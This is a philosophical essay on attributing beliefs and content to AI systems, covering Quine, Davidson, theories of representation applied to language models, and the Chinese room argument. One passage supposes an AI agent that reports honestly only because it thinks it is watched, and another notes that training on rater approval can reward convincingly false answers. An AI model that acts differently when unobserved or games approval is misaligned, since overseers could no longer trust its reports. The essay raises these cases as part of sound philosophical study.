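Clara might protest that she knows how likely she thinks rain is. Searle objected similarly to Quine in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). If behaviour is all the evidence there is, nothing distinguishes meaning *rabbit* from meaning *undetached rabbit part*. But Searle says he knows that he means a rabbit when he says "rabbit", and he concludes that behaviour cannot be all there is to meaning. Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, describes this as an attempt to turn Quine's thesis into a *reductio ad absurdum* of his behaviourism. Searle adds that nobody could follow Quine's argument without already understanding the difference between the two meanings.

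A defender of Quine can reply to the last point that English speakers use "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differently, which is enough for them to follow the argument but does not show that one of the two is the only correct translation of "gavagai". This reply does not answer the whole objection, because Quine held that meaning is indeterminate in one's own language too. Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority* that Searle and Simon Blackburn think this leaves people with no determinate meanings of their own to know.

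Davidson has a better answer. He agrees that a speaker knows she means Rome by "Rome". She knows, for example, that she cannot swap "Rome" for "the area 100 miles south of Rome" in what she says. But an interpreter who uses the odd scheme preserves that difference by shifting the second phrase 100 miles as well. Her knowledge favours neither scheme, so she has missed nothing about her own meaning. Davidson also thinks that people must generally know what they mean, since nobody could interpret a speaker who was usually wrong about it.

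This shows that self-knowledge and indeterminacy are compatible. Searle may still be right that there is a further fact about what he means, but he cannot prove it by pointing out that he knows his own meaning. By contrast, if Clara says "I think rain is less likely than heads", an interpreter who assumes that people are usually right about their own beliefs has a reason to prefer the 25% interpretation. Speech is behaviour too, so behaviour can reveal more than bets do, but only given that assumption and only if the interpreter has understood the word "likely".

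### Interpreting AI systems

That assumption is harder to justify for a language model, which has learned from human text how people talk about their own thoughts. It might output "I think rain is unlikely" whether or not it has that belief. Researchers may therefore need other evidence to find out what an AI system believes.

Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, objects that Quine's and Davidson's problem arises here too. According to interpretationism, a system's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, but several incompatible sets of attitudes may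 do so equally well. There would then be no single sequence of thoughts to record, and the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter principles that single out one interpretation.

Whether behaviour settles a subject's beliefs and desires could matter a great deal for deciding whether to trust an AI system. Suppose an AI agent has always reported its test results honestly. It may want to be honest, or it may want approval and believe that someone checks every report. Researchers could tell it that nobody is checking, but if it stayed honest, an interpreter could say that it still wanted approval and did not believe them.

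The argument is strongest against anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Chalmers would also use a system's weights, activations and training history, which researchers can often inspect far more fully than a brain. If an AI system hired umbrellas as Clara does, researchers could look for an internal state that changes with the evidence for rain but not with how bad it would be to get wet. Such a state would be good evidence of how likely the system takes rain to be, and might well decide between the rival attributions of belief and desire. But the researchers would still have to explain why that state represents the probability of rain rather than, say, the forecast.

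## What makes an inner state about one thing rather than another?

If a state inside an AI system leads it to hire an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, the state may represent rain or only the forecast. As long as the forecasts are good, the system behaves the same way in both cases. A theory of content would explain what settles the matter. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey the main theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and ask whether language models meet their conditions. Searle took aboutness as basic, but most of these theories try to explain it through causes, probabilities and history. Some look upstream, at what brings a state about, and others look downstream, at what the state goes on to do. (A few philosophers base content on conscious experience instead.)

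### What a state indicates

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from the way smoke carries information about fire. As Goldstein and Levinstein report his 1981 condition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if and only if, given suitable background conditions,

P(*p* | *s*) = 1

If a thermometer is working properly and reads 20 degrees, there is no chance that the room is at 10 degrees, whether or not anyone looks at the reading. The condition that a state must rule out alternatives in this way suits instruments and simple senses, whose states depend closely on one feature of their surroundings.

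The information-based account has more trouble with mistakes. Suppose Tom has an inner state, H, which horses usually set off. On a dark night a cow sets it off too, and we want to say that Tom has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if 98 of every 100 occurrences of H are due to horses and two are due to cows in the dark, the probability of a horse given H is only 0.98, so H does not carry the information that there is a horse. It does carry the information that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, because the probability of that given H is 1. If this is what H means, Tom has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement).

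Some theorists require only that a state make *p* more probable. H makes it more probable that there is a horse, but also that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, and that there is a large animal, so this weaker condition does not single out one content.

Dretske's own solution was to let the learning period fix the content. If H carried the information that there was a horse by the time Tom had finished learning to recognise horses, then H means *horse*, and any cow that sets it off later causes an error. But a cow in the dark would also have set off H during Tom's lessons if one had wandered past, so what H means would depend on which animals happened to turn up.

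### Which link depends on which

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, proposed to compare the causal links themselves. In Tom's case the comparison goes like this:

1. Horses cause H.
2. Cows in the dark also cause H, because they look like horses.
3. If horses did not cause H, cows in the dark would not cause it either.
4. If cows in the dark did not cause H, perhaps because Tom had better eyesight, horses would still cause it.

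The cow link depends on the horse link, but not the other way round. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and concluded that such a state means *horse*. His theory allows for frequent mistakes. If Tom worked nights on a dairy farm, cows might set off H more often than horses did, but the cow link would still depend on the horse link.

The look of a horse is a harder case for the theory. If that look stopped causing H, the horses Tom sees would stop causing it too. But if horses came to look different, a life-size model with the old look would still cause H. By Fodor's test, then, H seems to mean *horsey look* rather than *horse*. Fodor could reply that Tom can also detect unseen horses by their whinnies or hoofprints, and that only horses connect all these signs. This reply may work for Tom, but not for an animal with only one way of detecting its prey.

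The natural explanation for why the third statement is true is that Tom takes the cow for a horse, but this assumes that H already means *horse*. Fodor held that only the pattern of dependence matters, whatever explains it. His position is consistent, but it requires an observer to find out what would happen if a link were broken, which is awkward to do. Researchers can at least try breaking links in a neural network.

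### What a state is for

Hearts pump blood and also make a noise. Their function is to pump, because pumping, not the noise, helped animals with hearts survive. A failing heart still has this function, although it performs it poorly. Teleological theories of content, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different versions, treat error in a similar way. A state can have the function of occurring when there is a fly and still occur when there isn't one.

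The usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at a speck of dirt. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that the frog's evolutionary history entitles us to say that it misrepresented the dirt as a fly. This account handles error better than Dretske's because it does not depend on how often the state goes wrong now or what triggered it during learning.

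But philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents. Neander, who looks at what the detector responds to, held that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving objects, because responding to such objects helped toads catch flies. On her view, a toad that snaps at a moving pellet has represented it correctly, even though it is not food. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who looks at what the response achieves. Shea asks which property of the objects explains why frogs kept the habit of snapping at them. The answer is that they were flies, or were nutritious, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Natural selection favoured the detector's response and its result together, and a frog that cannot tell a fly from a pellet behaves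 the same way on either account.

Millikan also explains what a state is about mainly by how it is used. When a bee returns to the hive and dances, other bees fly off in search of nectar, and they find it only if the dance corresponds in the right way to where the nectar is. For Millikan, the dance is about nectar because the bees that respond to it need that correspondence.

The best-known objection comes from Davidson, who in 1987 imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Swampman is a problem for teleological theories because he has no evolutionary history, so none of his states has a function. On the classical version of the theory, he is not thinking about the house or anything else.

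Shea's version softens this result. He holds that a system can get functions not only from natural selection but also from learning from feedback and from behaviour that helps an individual persist. Swampman would presumably begin to acquire contents as soon as he drank some water and benefited from it. But someone who thinks he could want the water before his first sip still has to reject the theory.

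### What a state does next

Role theories explain what a state is about by how the thinker reasons with it. They work best for words such as "and". Anyone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet", understands the word, even though there is no object called *and* to cause their thoughts. On this view, Tom's state H means *horse* partly because it leads him to conclusions such as that there is an animal in front of him and that he could perhaps ride it.

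The holism objection starts from the fact that people draw different inferences. Clara believes that horses can sleep standing up, and Tom does not. If every inference helps to fix content, their thoughts about horses have different contents, so they cannot disagree about how horses sleep. The content of Tom's thoughts about horses would also change each time he learned something new about them. A role theorist can reply that only some inferences count, such as the one from *horse* to *animal*. She then has to say which ones count and why, but Quine argued that nobody can draw a principled line between what belongs to a word's meaning and what people merely believe. Or she can say that Tom's and Clara's thoughts have similar contents, which may be enough for everyday purposes. But to say how similar they are, she needs a way to compare the contents of the other thoughts involved in their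 inferences.

A thought's role in reasoning can also fail to determine what the thought is about. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) gives the example of two people whose brains are organised in exactly the same way, but one lives around water and the other around a different clear liquid. They reason identically, but only the first has beliefs about water.

Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples labeled with the 1's location. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the model could then name directions that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that "left" and "right" no longer had their usual meanings. GPT-3 apparently had a stable pattern of relations among directions, but it needed the examples to connect that pattern to a particular grid.

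### Why many theories combine the two

A state can match something in the world without representing it. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades happen to match some relation among things in the person's surroundings. No process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so it would be strange to say the shades represent anything. Carrying information is therefore not enough for representation if nothing uses that information, and the example of the two people with different liquids suggests that use inside the head is not enough either.

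Certain cells in a rat's brain are each active when the rat is in a particular place in a maze, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through this pattern while the rat is standing still, and so finds the shortest way to a goal. The pattern corresponds to the layout of the maze, and the rat's planning succeeds because of this correspondence.

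Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that a state represents something only if it stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also takes into account the parts of the system that use the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories of this kind explain what a state means within a system that already has parts able to use it, but not how such a system arises.

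### Can training replace natural selection?

Language models did not evolve, but training repeatedly adjusts their weights to reduce their errors, so settings that help tend to be kept. Unlike mutations, these adjustments are not random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter, because evolution and training both make some outcomes count as success and others as failure. They seem to be right, and on Shea's version, learning from feedback is enough anyway.

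It is harder to say what training selects *for*. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, a model has to predict the next word of human text. Williams asks the reader to imagine that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and still write "Warsaw". Pre-training would reward a model for answering "Warsaw", even though the answer is false, because that is what people write. This is much like the problem with the frog, since true sentences and likely sentences usually coincide, as flies and small dark moving things do. A state that helps to predict one will therefore usually help to predict the other.

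Looking inside a model does not immediately settle what its inner states are about. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues added a certain list of numbers to a model's activations for "Poland", and the model answered "Warsaw". When they added the same list to its activations for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The method had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the model uses an internal relation between countries and capitals. That relation could still hold only between the words for them.

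Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model may need to represent the world to predict text well. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Li's team then trained separate classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the team altered the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Training had apparently favoured states that track the board because such states help to predict the next move.

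This is good evidence that prediction can select for states about something other than the text. But Othello is a favourable case, because a list of moves determines the position on the board. Articles about Poland don't determine where its capital is in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the argument works best for domains with formal rules, and they are more confident about later training. If developers train a model to give accurate answers, states survive partly because they carry information about how things are.

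Grindrod objects that it would be odd if training after pre-training, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model has content, when pre-training is what made the models so impressive. But a state can acquire a function through a short period of selection as well as a long one, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later training has become increasingly central to what models can do. A more serious difficulty is that people who rate a model's answers reward whatever seems true to them, so they may select for answers that are true or convincingly false, which is the disjunction problem again. Training on tasks with a reliable check, such as writing a program that must run and give the right result, avoids some of this because a persuasive explanation of why a failed program should have worked is not rewarded.

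### Is text enough?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could not learn what words refer to. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word to one. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

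Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a long causal chain connects cats to a model's activations, since cats cause people to write about them and that writing affects the activations. People's thoughts often depend on similar chains. Grindrod gives the example of Aristotle, whom people today know only through texts and what others say. A state can also represent something that doesn't cause it. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both.

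Williams sees a difficulty for such replies. People talk about absent, past, future and imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This counts against treating each use of the word as a report of what is in front of the speaker. But a large body of text can carry information about coconuts in general, such as that they grow on palms, and a model could pick that up even if none of the writers was looking at a coconut. A person who has only read about coconuts is in much the same position, except that she has seen other fruit and trees, whereas a model trained only on text has no direct experience of anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial.

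The octopus argument does not apply as it stands to the many models that also take in images. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that images are enough, since a model might represent only patterns of pixels, just as it might represent only patterns of words. They also don't think that attaching a language model to a robot body automatically helps. They are more impressed by robots whose training connects seeing and acting, so that training keeps inner states because they help the robot bring about some result in the world.

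Grindrod asks instead whether the sentences a model produces mean anything. He applies Millikan's view that words survive because speakers and hearers benefit from using them in certain ways. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned", the past uses of those words don't explain why the marks are there. A language model produces a word partly because of the purposes the word has served in human writing, so the model's use of it belongs to the same history. This is a plausible reason to think the model's sentences have their ordinary meanings. But "It is raining" can mean that it is raining even if nothing in the model represents rain, and Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's inner states content.

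### Theories without the human parts

Cappelen and Dever think that a network's internal computations are mostly the wrong place to look for content. They compare the search to examining a banknote's threads to find out what makes it valuable. They argue that content, like value, depends on how a thing is connected to its surroundings and to other people's practices. Existing theories of these connections were built around humans, so they propose removing whatever is peculiar to humans and keeping the more general pattern.

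Cappelen and Dever use the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary program that classes a woman called Lucie as a high-risk borrower. According to Kripke, a name such as "Feynman" refers to Feynman because someone gave it to him and others passed it on, each intending to refer to the same person as the speaker they learned it from. SmartCredit has never named anything and has no such intentions, but its developers trained it on past cases they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk". Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training takes the place of naming and connects the program's output to the property of being high risk.

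The disjunction problem comes back here. If a programmer mislabels three safe borrowers as high risk, the program's output might mean *high risk*, or *high risk or one of those three*. The formula that scores the program's errors could also affect what the output means. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.01 that a borrower is high risk, and she is. Lowering that probability to 0.001 would increase the penalty by less than 2% under the Brier score, a common measure, but by 50% under log loss, another common one. Programs trained with different measures may therefore treat unusual borrowers differently, and one could argue that their outputs have different meanings.

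To choose between such options, Cappelen and Dever recommend the theory of content that gives the *interpreter* the most knowledge. They accept that the answer may then depend on what a bank plans to do with the results. That seems acceptable for a credit-scoring tool, whose purpose comes from the bank, but the content of Tom's thought about a horse surely doesn't change because an observer has changed her plans. Cappelen and Dever apply their proposal only to a program's outputs and leave its internal states for later work.

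### Attributing content and justifying it

People can attribute content without any of these theories, but they need part of one when they disagree about whether the umbrella system's state represents rain or only the forecast. If content depends on what a state indicates most reliably, the state probably represents the forecast, because it follows the forecast even when the forecast is wrong. If content depends on selection, it matters whether training rewarded the system for staying dry or for repeating the forecast. Two researchers who hold different theories could therefore agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about what the state represents.

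Attributing content to a machine's inner state may not require a complete theory of content. In Othello-GPT, the state for a square carries information about that square and affects the predicted moves, and training presumably kept it because it helped. Someone can defend attributing content to that state without deciding which of these facts matters most. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that language models meet the main conditions set by theories of representation based on information, causal power, reasoning, structure and selection. This is a strong case that some states inside the models represent something, but weaker evidence about *what* they represent, since the theories can disagree about that, as they do for the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which they think also require stable dispositions to act.

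Chalmers suggests that researchers can put off the question of whether a system has a mind by attributing "generalized" attitudes to it. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that it is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. But researchers who speak of a system's "models" and "goals" instead of its beliefs and desires still have to say what these are about, and the answer may be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that training gives networks partly alien contents, which divide up the world in ways no human concept does. If so, "it represents rain" could be the best available description of a network's state and still be only roughly correct.

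## What does the Chinese room argument show?

Causes, training and use could each in principle help give a computer's inner states content. In the 1970s, some researchers in artificial intelligence thought the right program alone could do this. They held that any machine with that program would understand language, whatever it was made of and however it got the program. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tried to refute this view with a thought experiment about a man in a room.

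### The man and the rule book

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story doesn't include this fact. The program could answer such questions too, because it stored general information about what happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" for the claims that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

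He then imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. Someone gives him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He does not know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", or that they call what he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and his answers in the two languages seem equally good to the people outside. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

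The man does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If that were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand it. A better program would not help, since he could follow that one without understanding Chinese either. Searle also concludes that the Turing test is inadequate, because the room would pass it without understanding Chinese. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950, and it counts a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a human in a written conversation.

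### The argument in four steps

*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) sets the argument out more formally. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are formal, so they consist of syntax.
2. Minds have contents, so they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
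4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The argument is valid if its words keep the same meaning throughout. If running a program were enough for having a mind, then by the second premise it would be enough for having contents. But by the first premise a program supplies only syntax, and by the third, syntax is not enough for contents. Searle states the second premise only for human minds. It must hold for all minds for the argument to work, but few people apart from eliminativists would object to extending it.

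The word "program" is also ambiguous. It can mean a string of symbols or the series of physical events that occurs when a computer runs it. Nobody thinks a program printed in a book understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a parody by Chalmers in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake. The argument in the parody fails because following a recipe involves physically working with ingredients such as flour and butter.

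Searle would answer that a cook who followed the recipe with sand would not get a cake. The same program can run on silicon chips, on water pipes, or on old beer cans powered by windmills, so strong AI cannot appeal to the physical properties of any one of these. This answer is good but incomplete, because machines that run the same program also share a pattern of causes, in which certain states bring about certain others. According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a pain because of its place in such a pattern, whatever the machine is made of. If "syntax" in the first premise covers this causal pattern, the third premise amounts to the claim that no such pattern could be enough for content, which functionalists deny.

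Searle says that the third premise is, at one level, true by definition, because formal elements have no meaning of their own. This is not enough to establish the premise, because properties with different definitions can still always occur together, as having three sides and having three angles do in polygons. The premise therefore has to rest on the story of the room.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but object that the third premise already assumes "90 percent" of the conclusion. They compare the story to an imagined critic's objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electricity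 and magnetism cannot be enough for light.

Maxwell was right, but the man was waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible light. The critic saw no light and wrongly concluded that the magnet produced nothing of the same kind as light. Churchland and Churchland think Searle makes the same mistake about meaning, which people understand even less well than Maxwell's contemporaries understood light.

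Searle replies that syntax, unlike electromagnetism, is not a physical phenomenon with causal powers that science might yet discover. This again raises the question of whether "syntax" includes the causal pattern in a running machine. The comparison shows that people cannot establish the third premise by looking at a slow, simple version of a process and finding no meaning there, though it does not show that the premise is false. Some critics, including Dennett, think the room's slowness matters, since a creature that took years to answer a question could not cope with a changing world. That seems to be a point about intelligence rather than understanding, because a very slow reader may still understand the story.

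### Could something other than the man understand?

Searle heard many objections when he gave the argument as a talk, and the journal that published his paper printed more than two dozen commentaries with it. The most common objection was the systems reply. The man is part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stock of symbols and his scratch paper. In a computer, the central processor does his job, and nobody expects a processor to understand anything by itself. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not.

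Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

That does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the brain solve tensor equations to guide the catch, but most cricketers could not solve one themselves. Similarly, a man who has memorised the rules contains the system but is not identical to it, so something in him might understand Chinese even if he does not. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, and the rules lead him to write the symbols for "rice porridge", although he had toast. He isn't lying, since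 he has no idea what the question was. The philosopher David Cole uses questions of this kind to argue that the answers do not express the man's own beliefs or memories. If they express anyone's, they must be someone else's.

Searle also compares the two "subsystems" in the man. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But that is what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and whether the subsystem knows more is the point in dispute. Searle replies that his opponents are the ones who beg the question, since their only reason for thinking the subsystem understands is that it takes in questions and gives the right answers. He points out that a stomach can also be described as processing information, though nobody thinks it understands anything.

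Searle is right that good answers do not prove that the subsystem understands Chinese. But he claimed to have shown that it does not, and his argument shows only that the man does not. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Searle had criticised for saying that thermostats have beliefs, also favoured the systems reply in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990).

A related objection, the virtual mind reply, is that a running program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system as a whole. It goes back to commentaries by Marvin Minsky and by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Cole supports it by imagining a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers display one set of memories and opinions, the Korean answers display another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. If there are two minds, they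 cannot both be identical to the one system that runs the program.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that someone's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding without affecting that person's own consciousness. Cole's example shows that *if* the program's answers come from minds, there are two of them, but it gives no separate reason to think that there are any. A novelist can write letters from two characters who disagree about everything, with only one mind at work. But to refute strong AI, Searle has to rule out any such minds, and the man's ignorance of Chinese does not do that.

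### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics accept that the room understands nothing but argue that an improved machine could understand. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs. It could then learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one.

Searle first points out that the robot reply gives up strong AI, because it requires causal relations with the outside world as well as a program. He then puts the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's arms. He does not know this, and to him they are just more squiggles.

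In his commentary, Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle's answer to the robot reply was a mistake. A man who shuffles symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot's camera and its inner states, but that does not mean every link is wrong. Fodor seems to be right. Searle's answer assumes that a connection with hamburgers can give a symbol content only if whoever handles the symbol knows about the connection. Theories that base content on causal links to the world do not require this knowledge, and no single neuron in a person's brain has it.

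The brain simulator reply proposes a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story. Searle responds by replacing the rule book with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right Chinese answer comes out of the pipes. Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the program copies only the formal structure of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. He argues that simulating digestion can't digest a pizza, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

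The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this version of the story relies on a different intuition. Readers of the original had to consider what the man would understand, which is fairly clear. Now they have to judge whether a vast system of pipes could understand, and they have no experience of anything like it. In his commentary, Ned Block warned that intuitions about which things can think are sometimes wrong. Steven Pinker mentions a science-fiction story in which aliens cannot believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

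The comparison with rainstorms does not settle the matter either. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it is not a biological heart. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is a real instance of it whenever being that sort of thing depends only on how its parts are organised. A simulated storm is not wet because wetness does not depend only on organisation. Functionalists and Searle disagree about whether understanding depends only on organisation.

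Zenon Pylyshyn's commentary illustrates the difficulty for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that respond to each signal exactly as the old cells did. She keeps talking as before. If understanding depends on the biology of the cells, she will at some stage stop meaning anything by her words, although neither she nor anyone else will report a change. This is hard to believe but not impossible. Searle could say that her understanding fades gradually, and that her reports cannot reveal this because the chips produce the same reports regardless.

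### Why knowing how it works might matter

The combination reply appeals to a robot that has a simulated human brain and behaves just like a person. Searle agrees that it would be rational, even "irresistible", to attribute intentional states to such a robot if we knew nothing more about it. But if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, he would withdraw the attribution and regard the robot as only "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

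Searle treats the robot's behaviour as good but not conclusive evidence, which seems reasonable. His reason for discounting it is less convincing. A complete account of the nerve cells in a dog's brain would presumably explain all the dog's movements without mentioning what the dog wants, but nobody would conclude that it wants nothing. So explaining behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires does not show that there are none. Searle would have to add that the dog's brain has the right causal powers and the robot's computer lacks them, but the robot example was supposed to help settle whether that is true.

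According to the other minds reply, behaviour is people's only evidence that others understand, so they should also attribute understanding to a computer that behaves the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what people attribute when they say that someone understands, not how they know it. He is right to insist on this distinction, which is the same as the one between having a state and being attributed it. But if a machine could behave exactly like someone who understands, an observer who attributes understanding only to the person should explain what the person has that the machine lacks.

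Some critics add the weaker objection that evolution could never have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation, since natural selection depends on what animals do. But feathers help birds fly even though bats fly without them. Likewise, understanding could be how human brains produce intelligent behaviour even if a machine could produce the same behaviour another way.

### Does a computation need an observer?

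In the 1990s Searle decided that his original argument had conceded too much by accepting that computers really do manipulate syntax. He now argued that symbols and programs are not part of physics. A voltage counts as a 1 only because people treat it as one. According to Searle, people could treat anything this way. The molecules in a wall are always moving, and some pattern in their movements will match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, if a program exists only relative to a mind that interprets it, then explaining the mind as a program is incoherent, because the explanation presupposes a mind.

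A simple machine shows what is wrong with the example of the wall. A counter at a shop door keeps track of whether the number of customers has been odd or even. It has two states and follows two rules:

- If someone comes in, change state.
- If nobody comes in, stay in the same state.

Suppose the counter starts at "even", and one customer comes in during the first minute, nobody during the second, and another customer during the third. The counter goes from "even" to "odd", stays at "odd", and returns to "even". Over the same period, the molecules in the shop wall pass through four arrangements. An observer can label these "even", "odd", "odd" and "even", and it will look as if the wall has run the same program.

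| | Start | After minute 1 | After minute 2 | After minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | – | One comes in | Nobody | One comes in |
| Counter | Even | Odd | Odd | Even |
| Wall, as labelled | Even | Odd | Odd | Even |
| Counter, if nobody had come in minute 3 | Even | Odd | Odd | Odd |
| Wall, if nobody had come in minute 3 | Even | Odd | Odd | Even |

The last two rows show the difference. If the second customer had stayed at home, the counter would have remained at "odd", but the molecules in the wall would have moved much as they did. Chalmers, Block and John Haugeland all make this kind of reply. To run a program, a thing must have states that depend on one another and on its inputs as the program specifies, including in circumstances that never arise. The wall does not meet that condition, but the counter does, whether or not anyone looks at it.

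However, the counter's causal structure does not determine what its states are *about*. The same device could track whether a lamp is on or off, with a switch press in place of a customer, because its two rules mention neither customers nor lamps. Searle is therefore right that a program does not determine what its states are about, and this supports a restricted version of his third premise without relying on the Chinese room example. But the same seems to be true of brains, as the example of the two people who live around different liquids suggests. If so, something outside the head helps determine content in both cases, and brains have no special advantage. Searle resisted this conclusion and continued to connect meaning with consciousness.

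### Learned weights and the Chinese gym

Schank's group wrote its program by hand, but a language model's weights come from training, and no programmer writes a rule about hamburgers. The model also carries out huge numbers of small calculations in parallel, so it does not look much like a man with a rule book. Churchland and Churchland thought this kind of difference mattered, a position known as the connectionist reply. They expected little from machines that follow explicit rules for symbols and had more hope for networks that work more like brains.

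Searle answers with the Chinese gym, an imagined hall full of men who speak only English. Each man does the work of some of the nodes and connections in a network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none of them understands the language. A single man could do all their calculations one after another, since any computation that runs in parallel can also run in sequence.

In principle, the man in the room could run a large language model by hand without understanding anything, because the weights would be only numbers to him. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word, so at one operation a second he would need over 6,000 years to produce each one. He could also carry out the training by hand, since training is a program too. If the original story refuted strong AI, the refutation would also apply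 to a model that learned its weights.

But the objection to Searle's treatment of the systems reply applies here with more force. An English speaker understands English even though no neuron in the speaker's brain does. Copeland therefore calls it an even more glaring fallacy to infer from each man's ignorance that the gym as a whole understands nothing. Searle accepts that a big enough gym might have mental features that the individual men lack, but says this would have nothing to do with computation.

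Training may still matter for reasons outside the program. If a random number generator happened to produce a trained network's weights, the result would be a kind of Swampman, with the same program but no history of learning. If content depends on that history, the trained network might represent hamburgers while its copy does not. Searle could accept this result, since it would mean that the program alone is not enough for content.

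In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room argument partly because it assumed a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese, which he regarded as close to science fiction. Programs now hold long conversations in Chinese every day, so it is no longer fanciful to ask what such a conversation would prove.

### How philosophers divide

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about a range of questions. Of the roughly 1,030 who answered the one about the Chinese room, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the room does not understand, and 18% the view that it does.

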